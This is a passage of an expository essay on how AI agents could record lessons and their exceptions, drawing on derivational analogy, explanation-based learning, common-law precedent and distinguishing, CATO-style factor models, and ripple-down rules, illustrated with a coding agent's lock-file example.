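CASEY stores an explanation of the answer, while derivational analogy, which Jaime Carbonell proposed in the 1980s, stores the reasons for the decisions that led to the answer. Carbonell's example is a programmer who has written the sorting algorithm quicksort in Pascal and now has to write it in LISP. Translating the Pascal line by line would give poor LISP code, so the programmer instead goes back over the original decisions, keeps those that don't depend on the language (such as splitting the list in two and sorting each part), and makes the others again.

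For each decision, the stored record holds the goal it served, the alternatives, and the reasons for choosing one and rejecting the others. Manuela Veloso developed the method further in a version of the planner PRODIGY. When the planner replays an old solution, it checks at each decision whether the original reasons still hold. If so, it makes the same choice without searching; otherwise, it skips the step or replans that part.

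Suppose the coding agent had recorded this in the first project: "Chose to delete the whole lock file instead of removing the stale entries one by one, because it was quicker and no entry needed keeping." In the second project, the agent would check the reason, find the security pin, and switch to removing the stale entries one by one. With only a plain condition recorded, it would have known to stop but not what to do instead.

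This works only for reasons the agent had at the time. If it never considered whether an entry might need keeping, it has nothing to recheck. An agent could also invent a justification afterwards, and the check would then test a reason that played no part in the choice.

### Faulty and partial theories

All of these methods derive conditions from a domain theory, so an error in the theory carries over into the conditions. The stacking theory includes the default that an end table weighs 5. Suppose a light wicker end table weighs 2 and someone wants to put a box that weighs 4 on it. The learned rule allows this because 4 is less than the default of 5, although the box is twice as heavy as the table. Mitchell and colleagues note that the theory can derive two different weights for the same table, and they leave this problem for future research.

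Robots run into the same difficulty when an action doesn't have the effect stated in its description. Fikes and colleagues list three possible repairs: remove the effect from the description, restrict the precondition to situations where the effect does occur, or change the action itself. They had no algorithm for choosing among these repairs. The choice resembles deciding whether to blame a bad outcome on the rule or on how it was applied.

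A gap in the theory is harder to spot than an error. If the gap prevents a proof, a strict learner safely learns nothing, but a learner that generalizes without a proof may learn a bad rule. Mitchell and colleagues discuss ANALOGY, a program by Patrick Winston's group that learned what makes something a cup. It had no general rules, only annotated examples, such as a suitcase whose handle helps to make it liftable. ANALOGY used the suitcase to explain why a particular cup is liftable, then implicitly assumed that the same link held for all objects. If an annotation omits a condition, so does the resulting rule. For example, if the link mentioned only the handle, a program would classify a bank vault with a handle on its door as liftable.

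A complete theory may also be impractical to use. The rules of chess determine whether any opening move is good, but nobody can work through the proof. Mitchell and colleagues note that people use approximations instead, such as treating a king as safe when friendly pieces surround it, and that a learner would then need to judge when to rely on them. Schank and Leake (1989) suggest building explanations by adapting remembered ones. This is often more realistic than proof, but the resulting conditions are plausible rather than guaranteed. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that anyone could list all the conditions for a real-world action.

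### The utility problem

Even correct conditions can make a system slower, because it has to test them every time a rule might apply, including when the rule turns out not to. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) require that applying a rule in PRODIGY save more time in total than the system spends testing whether the rule applies. Minton (1988) adds in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* that most earlier systems of this kind never checked whether their rules met this requirement.

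Minton's version of PRODIGY estimated the utility of each rule as

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of testing it

and discarded rules whose utility was negative. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, applies on one occasion in 50, and takes 5 milliseconds to test. Its utility is 200/50 − 5 = −1 millisecond per occasion, so the system is better off without it. A few hundred such rules would slow it down noticeably, even though each one is correct and useful when it applies.

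Rules derived from explanations tend to be slow to check because every fact in the proof becomes a condition to test. Fikes and colleagues worried that a long plan would accumulate more preconditions than their theorem prover could handle. They suggested planning with only the main preconditions at first, for instance by ignoring whether doors are open, since the robot can usually open them.

Some domains make the problem much worse. Etzioni (1990) argues in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that PRODIGY's success depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same reasoning step. For example, explaining how to reach the bottom block of a tower by removing the blocks one at a time yields conditions that fit only towers of that height, so the learner needs a separate rule for each height.

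Minton's formula counts only time, which made sense for PRODIGY because its rules helped it search for plans faster. A coding agent's lesson can also do damage, so a better formula for such lessons would add the expected harm that the test prevents. For example, an agent might spend thirty seconds reading a project's history to find out why someone pinned a package. This test will probably waste time on most projects, but it is still worthwhile if it occasionally stops the agent from reopening a security hole.

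### What an agent would need

To derive trustworthy conditions in this way, an agent needs:

1. A complete statement of its goal, including the side effects that it must avoid.
2. An accurate model of what each action requires, what it changes and what it destroys.
3. A record of the situation before it acted, with every fact that the explanation uses. This includes absences, such as the fact that no package was under a security pin.
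4. A way to verify the explanation, so that it does not store a merely plausible story as a set of conditions.
5. An affordable way to test the resulting conditions in each new situation.

To learn from failures, it also needs a reliable sign that something went wrong.

Standard planning problems supply most of this because each problem comes with an exact description of every action. Two of the ideas in Fikes and colleagues' paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, are replacing names with variables and reasoning backwards from the goal. A 2026 blog post with the same title reports that these two ideas can still produce policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

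A coding agent has only some of the knowledge needed to explain why a lesson worked. Package files declare which versions of other packages each library accepts, so an agent could prove that an old lock-file entry clashed with an upgrade. They don't usually record why a maintainer chose a particular version. A language model can suggest likely reasons from its general knowledge, but somebody still has to test them. The maintainer who pinned the package knew the reason, and a sentence in the project's history would supply the fact missing from the agent's proof, if the agent's goal leads it to look there.

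## Distinguishing a precedent in the common law

Judges can't prove the conditions of a ruling the way STRIPS proved the conditions of a plan, because nobody has a complete theory of how people should treat each other. In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a court settles the dispute in front of it and explains why, and later courts work out which other cases the decision applies to. A decision that settles a disputed point of law is a precedent. Later courts may have to follow it even if they think it was wrong, but they can decline to apply it when the facts differ in a way that matters.

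### Ratio, dicta and the duty to follow or distinguish

In *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), the legal philosopher Grant Lamond explains that a typical judgment sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning, its ruling, and the result. The ruling, called the ratio decidendi or ratio, is the part that has authority over later courts. One can usually state it as the facts that were sufficient for the result.

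Remarks about the law in a judgment that are not part of the ratio are obiter dicta, which later courts may disregard. *Precedent in English Law* (Leggatt, 2024), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, quotes a standard textbook's definition of the ratio as any ruling on a point of law that the judge treated, expressly or by implication, as a necessary step to the conclusion. Chief Justice Vaughan had already written in 1672 that an opinion has no judicial force if the court could have given the same judgment without it, or with the opposite opinion.

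When the facts of a new case fall within the ratio of a binding precedent, the court can follow the precedent and decide the same way, or distinguish it by identifying a difference in the facts that justifies another result. Far fewer courts can overrule a precedent, which ends its authority. For example, the English Court of Appeal could distinguish a decision of the House of Lords, the UK's highest court until 2009, but could not overrule it.

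Lamond illustrates this with a trust, in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. The trustee wrongfully gives some of the property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. Suppose a later case has the same facts, except that the recipient has used the gift as security for a loan.

| Fact | Side it favours | First case | Later case |
|---|---|---|---|
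| The recipient has trust property | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes |
| The trustee transferred it in breach of trust | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes |
| The recipient did not pay for it | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes |
| The trustee had good title to it | Recipient | Yes | Yes |
| The trustee had the legal power to transfer it | Recipient | Yes | Yes |
| The recipient acted in good faith | Recipient | Yes | Yes |
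| The recipient relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it | Recipient | No | Yes |

The first court rules that someone who receives trust property in breach of trust, and has not paid for it, must return it. This ratio uses only the top three facts. The next three supported the recipient but weren't enough to change the result.

The later case falls within that ratio because all of the top three facts are present. But the later court may distinguish the first case by ruling that a recipient can keep the property if the top three facts hold and she has also relied on the gift to her disadvantage. (The beneficiary can still claim the property's value from the trustee.) The original ruling would then cover only recipients who have not relied on the gift in this way. In the terms used for lessons, the later court would have added an exception.

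A court that distinguishes a precedent must observe two formal limits:

1. Its ruling must keep every factor in the earlier ratio. The court is making an exception for recipients who did not pay, so its ruling must say that they did not pay. It can't use the occasion to change the law for buyers.
2. Its ruling must still support the result of the earlier case. The first recipient had not relied on the gift, so she would still have to return the property.

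Suppose the later court instead wanted to let the recipient keep the property because she had acted in good faith. The first recipient also acted in good faith, so the same exception would have reversed the result in the first case, and the court can't make it. Good faith is not in the ratio, so a judge who read only the ratio would not know that this argument was unavailable.

### How general is the ruling?

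Applying either limit requires knowing the ratio, but the same facts can support narrower or wider versions of it. The standard illustration is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). In August 1928 a friend bought Mrs Donoghue a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. The bottle was opaque, and she had already drunk some when the remains of a decomposed snail floated out. She became ill and sued the manufacturer, with whom she had no contract. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that if her allegations were true, the manufacturer had owed her a duty of care.

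Her case had failed in the Scottish appeal court because that court had recently rejected similar claims about a mouse in ginger beer. Lord Buckmaster, who dissented in the House of Lords, said the only ground for distinguishing the two cases was that "a mouse is not a snail". Nobody thought that this difference mattered, but it was much less clear which other differences did. The ginger beer could be described as a beverage, something people consume, an article for human use, or a thing that can cause injury if made carelessly, and each description gives the ruling a different scope. A handout from the Insurance Institute of London quotes the legal scholar R. F. V. Heuston's deliberately absurd narrow version of the ruling, in which the duty concerns only opaque ginger beer bottles, dead snails and Scottish women.

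Lord Buckmaster feared the wide versions. He argued that if manufacturers owed this duty for ginger beer, they must owe it for every article, and builders must owe it for houses: "If one step, why not fifty?" Lord Atkin, in the majority, thought the duty must also cover goods such as soap, ointment and cleaning powder. But he warned judges against stating the law more widely than a case requires, because they might leave out essential factors.

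Three years after the ginger beer decision, the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, applied it to woollen underwear in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited* (1935). An Adelaide doctor had bought underwear containing a chemical left over from manufacture, and developed dermatitis so severe that he spent 17 weeks in bed. The official summary of the 1932 case refers to a product "intended for human consumption", whereas the 1935 summary refers only to "products".

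The sealed, opaque bottle also turned out to be inessential. A shopkeeper could have opened the underwear's paper parcels, but no reasonable examination would have revealed the chemical. The important fact in both cases was that nobody between the factory and the customer could be expected to find the defect.

A court's reasoning is the best guide to the right level of generality, just as a causal explanation guided CHEF in generalising from beef and broccoli to any meat with any crisp vegetable. But the reasoning often doesn't settle the level. Even "did not pay" in the trust case can be read in several ways, because the first recipient, who paid nothing, also paid less than the market price and less than the beneficiary would have accepted. If the court did not explain why payment matters, a later court can't tell whether a token payment would have been enough.

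### Precedents as rules

Legal philosophers disagree about what a precedent is. A good test of each account is whether it explains two features of distinguishing. A lower court may narrow a higher court's ruling that it has no power to overrule, but it may not do so by relying on a fact that was already present in the earlier case.

Joseph Raz, Frederick Schauer and Larry Alexander hold, in different versions, that a precedent lays down a rule. On this view, the first court to decide the trust case made a rule for everyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it, much as a legislature might have done. This fits the way lawyers separate the binding ratio from non-binding dicta.

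Distinguishing is harder to explain, because one would expect the lower court to have to apply the higher court's rule when the facts meet its conditions. Raz answers that every court has a limited power to amend such rules. It may add a condition, as long as the amended rule would still produce the earlier result. This allows an exception for reliance on the gift but rules out one for good faith. A defender of Raz could add that an exception for good faith would amount to overruling the first case, which a lower court can't do.

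Lamond objects that it is unclear why lower courts should have such a peculiar power. Rules are useful because they treat a class of cases alike despite their differences, and this power lets a court avoid applying a rule by finding a difference. Leggatt makes a similar point about this power, and doubts that lawyers think of themselves as amending rules when they distinguish cases.

Raz and Schauer suggest restrictions that would make the power to distinguish less odd. Raz suggests that the later court should make only the changes the earlier court would have made. Schauer suggests a presumption against distinguishing, which the later court would need a good reason to overcome. Lamond replies that neither restriction matches what courts do. Courts sometimes ask what the earlier court would have said, but they often don't, and no rule of law requires them to.

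Alexander objects that Raz makes the power to distinguish too large. *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) reports his argument that a later court can always find some fact that was present in one case and absent in the other. If the court can add that fact as a condition, the constraint is "illusory". *Reasoning by Precedent* (Stevens, 2018) gives the example of a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes another for doing the same, and insists that this is consistent because one of the children has a missing tooth.

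Judges have come close to this. In 1959 Lord Denning disagreed with an earlier House of Lords decision about a paint shop and, Leggatt reports, accepted it as binding only "if there is another such paint shop anywhere".

Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin would abolish distinguishing to prevent this. The recipient who borrowed against her gift would then have to return it, because she meets every condition of the rule. Alexander and Sherwin admit that courts don't work this way, but consider that a minor drawback if precedents really constrain judges. A coding agent that treated its saved lesson as this kind of rule would delete the lock file whenever the stated conditions held, whatever else it noticed about the project.

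### Precedents as applications of principles

Stephen Perry, Michael Moore and Ronald Dworkin argue that a precedent's force comes from its justification. On this account, the ratio is only a convenient summary of what the underlying principles require on certain facts. The idea is an old one in England. Leggatt quotes Lord Mansfield as saying in 1774 that "precedents serve to illustrate principles".

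On this account, a lower court that distinguishes a precedent leaves the higher court's principle untouched and finds that it doesn't support the same result on the new facts. The account also explains why a court can't distinguish a precedent solely by pointing to a fact that was already present in the earlier case. If the principle justified the first result even though the recipient acted in good faith, then good faith alone can't show that the principle fails to apply.

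However, courts also distinguish cases to which the original justification still applies. In the trust case, one argument for the beneficiary is that nobody can transfer a greater interest in property than they possess. This is also true when the recipient has borrowed against the gift, but her loan is a new consideration that may outweigh the principle. The justification for the first decision is therefore not enough to decide the later case.

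Moore and Dworkin can reply that courts are bound by the principles that best fit and justify the whole body of past decisions, not by the first decision's own justification. Those principles may well include one that protects people who rely on gifts. But this reply makes it harder to explain why the ratio matters. A court must follow or distinguish a precedent only if the facts of the case before it fall within the ratio. If the principles were binding, the court would also have to extend the precedent to every other case they covered.

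Courts don't extend a rule to similar cases when they find the rule objectionable. English law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly saw this rule as archaic and objectionable, and Lamond notes that nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

Dworkin partly accommodates this by separating two kinds of force. As Capps explains, a precedent has "enactment force" over the cases that its ruling covers and "gravitational force" over similar cases beyond it. If a decision is a mistake under the best set of principles, it loses its gravitational force, but lower courts must still apply its ruling. This also weakens Dworkin's answer about good faith. A judge may conclude that the first trust case was wrongly decided because the court gave good faith too little weight. Only a separate doctrine of strict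 precedent, not the principles, would then require a lower court to apply the ruling.

### Precedents as decisions on the balance of reasons

Lamond's *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) proposes a third account, in which a precedent is a decision about which side had the better reasons on the facts of one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. The ratio lists the facts that supplied the winning reasons. The decision also shows that the other facts in the case, alone or together, were not enough to defeat those reasons.

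A lower court that makes an exception for reliance therefore doesn't contradict the higher court or amend its ruling. The higher court never weighed reliance, because no one in its case had relied on the gift. But it did weigh good faith, and decided that other considerations outweighed it. If a lower court now made an exception for good faith, it would imply that the higher court had struck the wrong balance.

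The main difficulty is that a judge who believes the first decision was wrong might use any difference to avoid following it. If the old case involved jewellery and the new one involves land, she might confine the decision to jewellery, since she thinks the reasons never supported the beneficiary. Lamond replies that she must assume the first decision was right, then ask whether the difference provides a better argument against that result than the first recipient had. If the type of property has no special relevance here, she must follow the precedent. The same test rules out the missing tooth as a ground for distinguishing the case.

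Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. To use Lamond's test, a judge must estimate how much weight a new fact would carry alongside a decision that she thinks weighed the old ones wrongly. This is a serious problem when the earlier decision seems badly wrong, since almost any new argument may then look sufficient to distinguish it. It is a smaller problem when the earlier case was close and she would have decided it the other way.

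Lamond's account answers both test questions most directly, but many of the objections to its rivals come from the encyclopedia entry he wrote. McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that the core of Lamond's account is equivalent to Raz's, meaning that the two permit and forbid the same decisions. Capps quotes a similar conclusion from John Horty, who has built formal models of precedent from the factors on each side. If McBride and Horty are right, someone could borrow the practice for other records without settling what a precedent is. Both accounts would require knowing which facts were present in the first case.

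### What courts keep on record

Courts therefore record much more than the ruling. A law report gives the facts at length, including those that favoured the losing side, and later courts need them to tell a new argument from one that has already failed. An agent that kept similar records would list the considerations it had overridden in its lock-file entry. Suppose it had noted that reinstalling would change the versions of forty other packages, and had gone ahead because none of those changes mattered. A later agent would then know that version changes alone are no reason to depart from the lesson, and that a security pin is a new consideration.

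Courts also have help in compiling the record, because each side's lawyer looks for facts in its favour. The trust judgment discusses the trustee's good title because the recipient's lawyer raised it. An agent that writes up its own success has no opponent to ask whether someone was relying on the old lock file. Even a law report contains only what somebody thought to raise, but two opposing parties will usually raise more than a single agent that is satisfied with its own work.

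Leggatt stresses that no proposition of the common law has a single authoritative form of words, so later courts can restate a ratio in light of the facts and reasoning. He has noticed that lawyers increasingly pick out a snippet of a judgment and treat it like a statute. An agent that stores only a one-sentence lesson has to read it this way, because it has nothing else to interpret.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham complained in the eighteenth century that ordinary people could not find the law when it was kept in case reports. He also objected that judges make exceptions and new rules only after somebody has acted. He called this "dog law", because people teach dogs by waiting until they do something wrong and then beating them. Agents that learn exceptions from failures have the same problem. It may be worse for agents, because a person who loses money or property has a reason to go to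 court, while a reopened security hole may go unnoticed.

### Authority and evidence

Courts and agents also have different reasons for reusing past decisions. Lamond points out that a person who repeats an old decision usually does so because it seems a reliable guide to what is right, and reconsiders if she begins to doubt it. A court, however, may have to follow a decision it believes is wrong. Schauer (2008) makes the same distinction between precedent and analogy in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*. People use analogies to help them make the best decision now, whereas a precedent is supposed to bind even a judge who disagrees with it.

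Capps's own theory shows how much difference this can make. He proposes that a judge respects a precedent by treating its ruling as certainly true and then revising her other beliefs to match. His example is *Bivens* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment implies a right to sue over unconstitutional searches. A lower-court judge must decide whether the Third Amendment implies a right to sue over the unlawful quartering of soldiers. She doubts that any amendment implies such a right, but thinks that if one does, the others probably do too.

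| Which amendments imply a right to sue? | Her probability before *Bivens* | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Only the Fourth | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Only the Third | 0.05 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0 |

She gets the last column by ruling out the two possibilities that contradict *Bivens* and scaling up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. Her probability that the Third Amendment implies a right to sue rises from 0.15 to 0.67, so she lets the case go ahead. Most theorists would say that *Bivens* does not bind a court in a quartering case, because its ruling does not cover such cases.

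Suppose instead that she treated the Supreme Court's opinion as ordinary evidence, and that it left her 70% sure that *Bivens* is right. Her probability for the Third Amendment would be 0.7 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.059, or about 0.48 (0.059 is the probability if *Bivens* is wrong), so she would dismiss the case. An agent should treat its lessons this way. A single success with the lock file is evidence that deleting it was sound, but the agent does not have to treat the matter as settled.

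*Donoghue v. Stevenson* is an authoritative precedent even though nobody proved its facts. According to the Insurance Institute's handout, the parties settled after the House of Lords ruled, so there was no trial and no witness testified about the snail. The precedent still stands because the House of Lords decided only what would follow if the allegations were true. But a lesson about which treatment works or which command fixes a build would be worth very little if nobody had checked that the original episode happened.

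The usual justifications for following even mistaken precedents are mostly fairness and predictability. In 1898 Lord Halsbury defended the House of Lords' practice of never departing from its own decisions by citing the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question. The House kept this practice until 1966.

Fairness is a weaker reason to follow precedent than it first appears. Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* argues that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is nearly useless without a standard for what counts as alike. Lamond adds that equality doesn't require a court to repeat a mistake. Equality matters most where the law could reasonably have gone either way, such as when someone innocently buys stolen goods and a court must choose between the buyer and the original owner.

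Some of an agent's choices are like this. If a project could use either of two equally good naming conventions, the agent should stick to the one it chose first. But deleting a lock file can be better or worse than leaving it, and the agent's having deleted one before matters only as evidence about the result.

An agent can therefore apply the courts' second limit without their deference to past results. Suppose it is considering departing from its lesson because of a security pin. If its records show that the first project had no such pin, it can keep the lesson and record an exception. If the first project had the same kind of pin, the agent has reason to think that deleting the lock file was a mistake there too. A lower court would have to disregard that argument, but the agent should investigate whether the rule is defective.

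## Recording exceptions formally, from legal factors to ripple-down rules

A court can read pages of facts in a law report to decide whether an old decision covers a new case, but a computer program needs those facts in a form it can compare. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have developed such forms, along with rules for when a difference between two cases justifies a different result. They have tested most of their ideas on one small area of American law, the misuse of trade secrets.

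### Factors in HYPO and CATO

HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s, generated arguments for both sides of trade-secret disputes. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, writes that it compared cases along thirteen dimensions, including the plaintiff's security measures. Having no measures favoured the defendant, strict measures favoured the plaintiff, and the range in between was neutral.

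CATO, which Vincent Aleven built in the 1990s to teach law students, turned the dimensions into 26 factors, thirteen for each side. A factor is a standard fact pattern that favours one side, and a case either has it or doesn't. For example, one factor for the plaintiff is that the defendant bribed an employee, and one for the defendant is that the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders.

In CATO, the absence of a factor is not normally a reason to decide for the other side. When an absence does matter, it has its own factor. "Took security measures" favours the plaintiff, "took no security measures" favours the defendant, and a case with half-hearted measures has neither factor. An agent's notes rarely distinguish between something that was absent and something that wasn't checked. If its lock-file entry doesn't mention a security pin, a later reader can't tell whether the agent looked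 for one and found nothing or never looked.

CATO's arguments have three steps, which Bench-Capon illustrates with these cases:

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Security measures, deception | Disclosed to outsiders, available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
| *NoMeasures* | Bribery | Disclosed to outsiders, available elsewhere | Defendant |
| New case | Security measures, bribery | Disclosed to outsiders, can be reverse-engineered | ? |

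1. The plaintiff cites *Deceived*, which shares two factors with the new case.
2. The defendant distinguishes it. Nobody deceived this plaintiff, and this product can be reverse-engineered. He also cites *NoMeasures* as a counterexample, since it shares two factors as well.
3. The plaintiff downplays the differences. Bribery is as improper as deception, so it can take deception's place. Reverse engineering is just another way to get the information honestly, and the plaintiff in *Deceived* won although the information was available elsewhere. *NoMeasures* is beside the point because that plaintiff took no security measures.

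CATO determines which substitutions make sense by using a hierarchy that groups factors under broader concerns. For example, bribery can replace deception because both come under "improper means".

A difference counts as a distinction only if the precedent has a factor for its winner that the new case lacks, or the new case has a factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked. Any other difference leaves the winner's position at least as strong as it was in the precedent. A weighted similarity score can't express this, because every mismatch lowers it. If the coding agent's first reinstall changed forty package versions and the next one would change only five, the score would fall, even though the difference makes it safer to delete the lock file.

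### The result model and the reason model

CATO generates arguments without determining which side must win. John Horty's models of precedent define when an earlier decision leaves a court no choice. In *The Logic of Precedent*, Horty (2025) treats the common law as a shared ranking of reasons that grows with each decision. A later court may decide as it likes, as long as it doesn't contradict the ranking.

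Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, set out the definitions. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A precedent consists of the factors that were present, the winning side, and a reason X drawn from the winner's factors. It ranks a reason Y for the winner's side above a reason Z for the loser's side if

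- Y contains every factor in X, and
- Z contains only factors that the loser had in that case.

X was enough to defeat all the loser's factors together, so it must also defeat any subset of them, and adding factors to X can only strengthen it. A set of precedents is consistent if it never ranks one reason both above and below another.

In the reason model, X is the reason the court gave. In the result model, X is all the factors that favored the winner, whether or not the court relied on them.

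Suppose a plaintiff wins a case with two factors in her favour and one against. The defendant deceived her (p1), she had taken security measures (p2), and she had disclosed the secret to outsiders (d1). The court says the deception was enough to decide the case for her. The precedent then ranks {p1} above {d1} under the reason model, but only {p1, p2} above {d1} under the result model. In later cases, d2 means the product can be reverse-engineered.

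| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p2, d1 | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| p1, d1 | Court may choose | Plaintiff must win |
| p2, d1 | Court may choose | Court may choose |
| p1, d1, d2 | Court may choose | Court may choose |

In the case with only p1 and d1, a court that finds for the defendant must rank {d1} above {p1}. This contradicts the precedent under the reason model but not under the result model, where the precedent shows only that p1 and p2 together defeat d1. Under the result model, the court can distinguish the precedent by pointing out that this plaintiff took no security measures.

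When d2 is also present, a court can find for the defendant under either model, since no earlier court has weighed d2. But under the reason model, the court's stated reason must include d2. If the court relied on the disclosure alone, it would again be ranking {d1} above {p1}. This is also why the later court in the trust example could not rely on good faith alone.

An agent that used the result model would apply a lesson only where every factor that supported it the first time was present again. This is cautious, but the agent would miss many situations where the lesson holds. The reason model gives lessons a wider scope, but an agent's stated reason is only a hypothesis about why something worked. If the reason is wrong, the agent will apply the lesson in cases where it fails. An agent could start with the result model and drop a supporting factor once the lesson has worked without it.

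Both models also assume that the precedents are consistent to begin with. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, point out that real ones may not be. In their example, a plaintiff who took security measures wins, even though she disclosed the secret and the product can be reverse-engineered. A second plaintiff took the same measures, disclosed nothing and was deceived, but she loses. The second plaintiff's case is stronger in every respect, so no ranking fits both decisions. Courts resolve such conflicts by preferring the more recent decision of the higher court. An agent has no higher court, but it can infer from the conflict that either one of the recorded outcomes is wrong or something unrecorded made the difference.

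### Too many ways to differ

With 26 factors, 13 favouring each side, there are 2^26, or about 67 million, possible fact situations. Consider a precedent with two factors on each side. Under the result model, it binds a court only if the new case has both of the winner's factors and none of the other eleven that favour the loser. The remaining thirteen factors can vary, so the precedent covers 2^13, or 8,192, situations. If the original court relied on only one of the winner's two factors, the reason model requires only that one in the new case, which doubles the number to 16,384.

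Most real disputes have only a handful of factors, so they are not spread evenly over these possibilities. Even so, a lawyer who wants to avoid following a precedent can nearly always find a factor to point to. Bench-Capon accepts this objection and says the reason model is only a partial answer to it.

He responds by comparing cases issue by issue instead of as wholes. To win a trade-secret claim, a plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that she kept it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Each issue involves only a few factors, and a difference on one issue is no reason to reject a precedent on another.

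*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), for example, concerned a recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The court held that the recipe could be a trade secret even though others could easily duplicate it. The defendant in *Mason* breached a confidence, whereas the defendant in the new case above bribed an employee. This difference distinguishes the cases when they are compared as wholes, but it has no bearing on whether the information was worth protecting, so *Mason* can still settle that issue.

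In Bench-Capon's scheme, each issue depends on at most five factors or sub-issues. Even under the result model, then, at most 32 (2^5) precedents would settle any one issue, and fewer than 150 would settle all of them. That number is realistic, because an earlier program for predicting trade-secret decisions used more than 180 cases.

The count assumes that the available precedents cover the right combinations. Someone also has to decide which factors bear on which issue, and that choice affects which arguments each side can make. In an earlier scheme, security measures counted only towards whether the information was kept secret. Bench-Capon also counts them towards whether it was valuable. Otherwise, the plaintiff in the bribery case could not answer the argument that information anyone can reverse-engineer is worthless as a secret.

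Bench-Capon also notes that many factors are matters of degree. The legal text behind CATO refers to the *extent* of the security measures and of the disclosures. CATO has one factor for disclosure to outsiders, which security measures can outweigh, and a stronger one for disclosure to the public, which they cannot. Someone must decide how to classify a case between the two before the formal comparison can start.

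The coding agent's lesson also involves at least two issues: whether reinstalling will make the tests pass, and whether deleting the lock file will lose anything worth keeping. The operating system may matter to the first issue but hardly matters to the second. If the agent recorded the two issues separately, a failed reinstall on another operating system would not cast doubt on what it had learned about pins.

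### Ripple-down rules and cornerstone cases

Factor-based systems need experts to list the factors in advance, whereas ripple-down rules let experts add conditions as mistakes are found. Paul Compton and his colleague Jansen proposed ripple-down rules in 1988 after working on GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. When it misinterpreted a patient's results, its maintainers edited the rules and checked them against a growing file of awkward cases, which they called cornerstone cases.

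Ripple-down rules avoid editing. Each rule has some conditions, a conclusion and two branches, "except" and "else". If a case meets the conditions, the system provisionally accepts the conclusion and follows the "except" branch to see whether a more specific rule applies. If not, it follows the "else" branch. The answer comes from the last rule whose conditions the case met. The coding agent's lesson might grow like this:

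- **Rule 1.** If the tests fail after an upgrade and the lock file holds old entries that clash with it, delete the file and reinstall. (Cornerstone: the first project.)
  - **Except, rule 2.** If someone has pinned a package for security, remove only the clashing entries. (Cornerstone: the second project.)
    - **Except, rule 3.** If a later release of the pinned package restores the security fix, delete the file and reinstall. (Cornerstone: a third project.)

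To correct a mistake, an expert supplies the case, the right conclusion and the conditions that identify the case. The system attaches the new rule to the one that gave the wrong answer and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, as a paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (2004) explains. This matters more as the number of rules grows. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes earlier systems whose developers wrote ad hoc rules for analysing questions and then struggled to manage how the rules interacted. The paper's own system adds rules one correction at a time.

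The conditions of a new exception must hold in the misjudged case but not in any earlier case that the parent rule got right. The stored cases therefore act as regression tests. The exception for security pins passes because the first project had no pin. If both projects used TypeScript, the system would reject an exception for TypeScript projects, because that exception would reverse the correct result for the first project. Courts face the same limit when they distinguish a precedent.

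However, the check also has the weakness that Alexander saw in Raz's account of precedent. It guarantees that the old answers stay right, but not that the agent has found the difference that matters. If only the second project used TypeScript, an exception based on the language would pass, although the language has nothing to do with the security hole.

An agent should keep a record of every project in which a rule worked, not just the one that led to the rule, because an irrelevant feature is less likely to separate a misjudged project from several earlier successes than from one. Suppose half of all projects have some irrelevant feature, and the misjudged project is one of them. There is a 50% chance that one earlier success lacks the feature, but only about a 3% chance that five all lack it.

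Ripple-down rules otherwise rely on an expert to reject irrelevant differences between cases. Compton and Jansen thought that experts partly make up their explanations to justify a conclusion in a particular context, so they did not expect an expert to state a rule that holds everywhere. The expert only has to say how the new case differs from earlier ones, which is much easier.

A local correction changes only the lesson it is attached to. If the agent has another lesson that recommends deleting the lock file after a merge conflict, the exception for security pins won't apply there. The agent would have to repeat the mistake, and somebody would have to notice, before that lesson got its own exception.

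### Can language models find the distinctions that matter?

An agent that maintains its own memory often has no expert to name the relevant difference, so the language model must find it. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether models can do this with CATO's factors. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and set three tasks, with 253 instances of each:

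1. List all the distinctions between the new case and the precedent.
2. Given CATO's hierarchy and one distinction, determine whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the other side could downplay it.
3. List all the significant distinctions, meaning those that a lawyer could emphasise and the other side could not downplay.

Suppose a plaintiff lost an earlier case because she had no security measures. The new plaintiff had none either, but the new defendant knew that the information was confidential. This difference is significant because nothing in the earlier case suggested that the defendant had been on notice. If the earlier defendant had signed a confidentiality agreement, the new defendant could have downplayed the difference.

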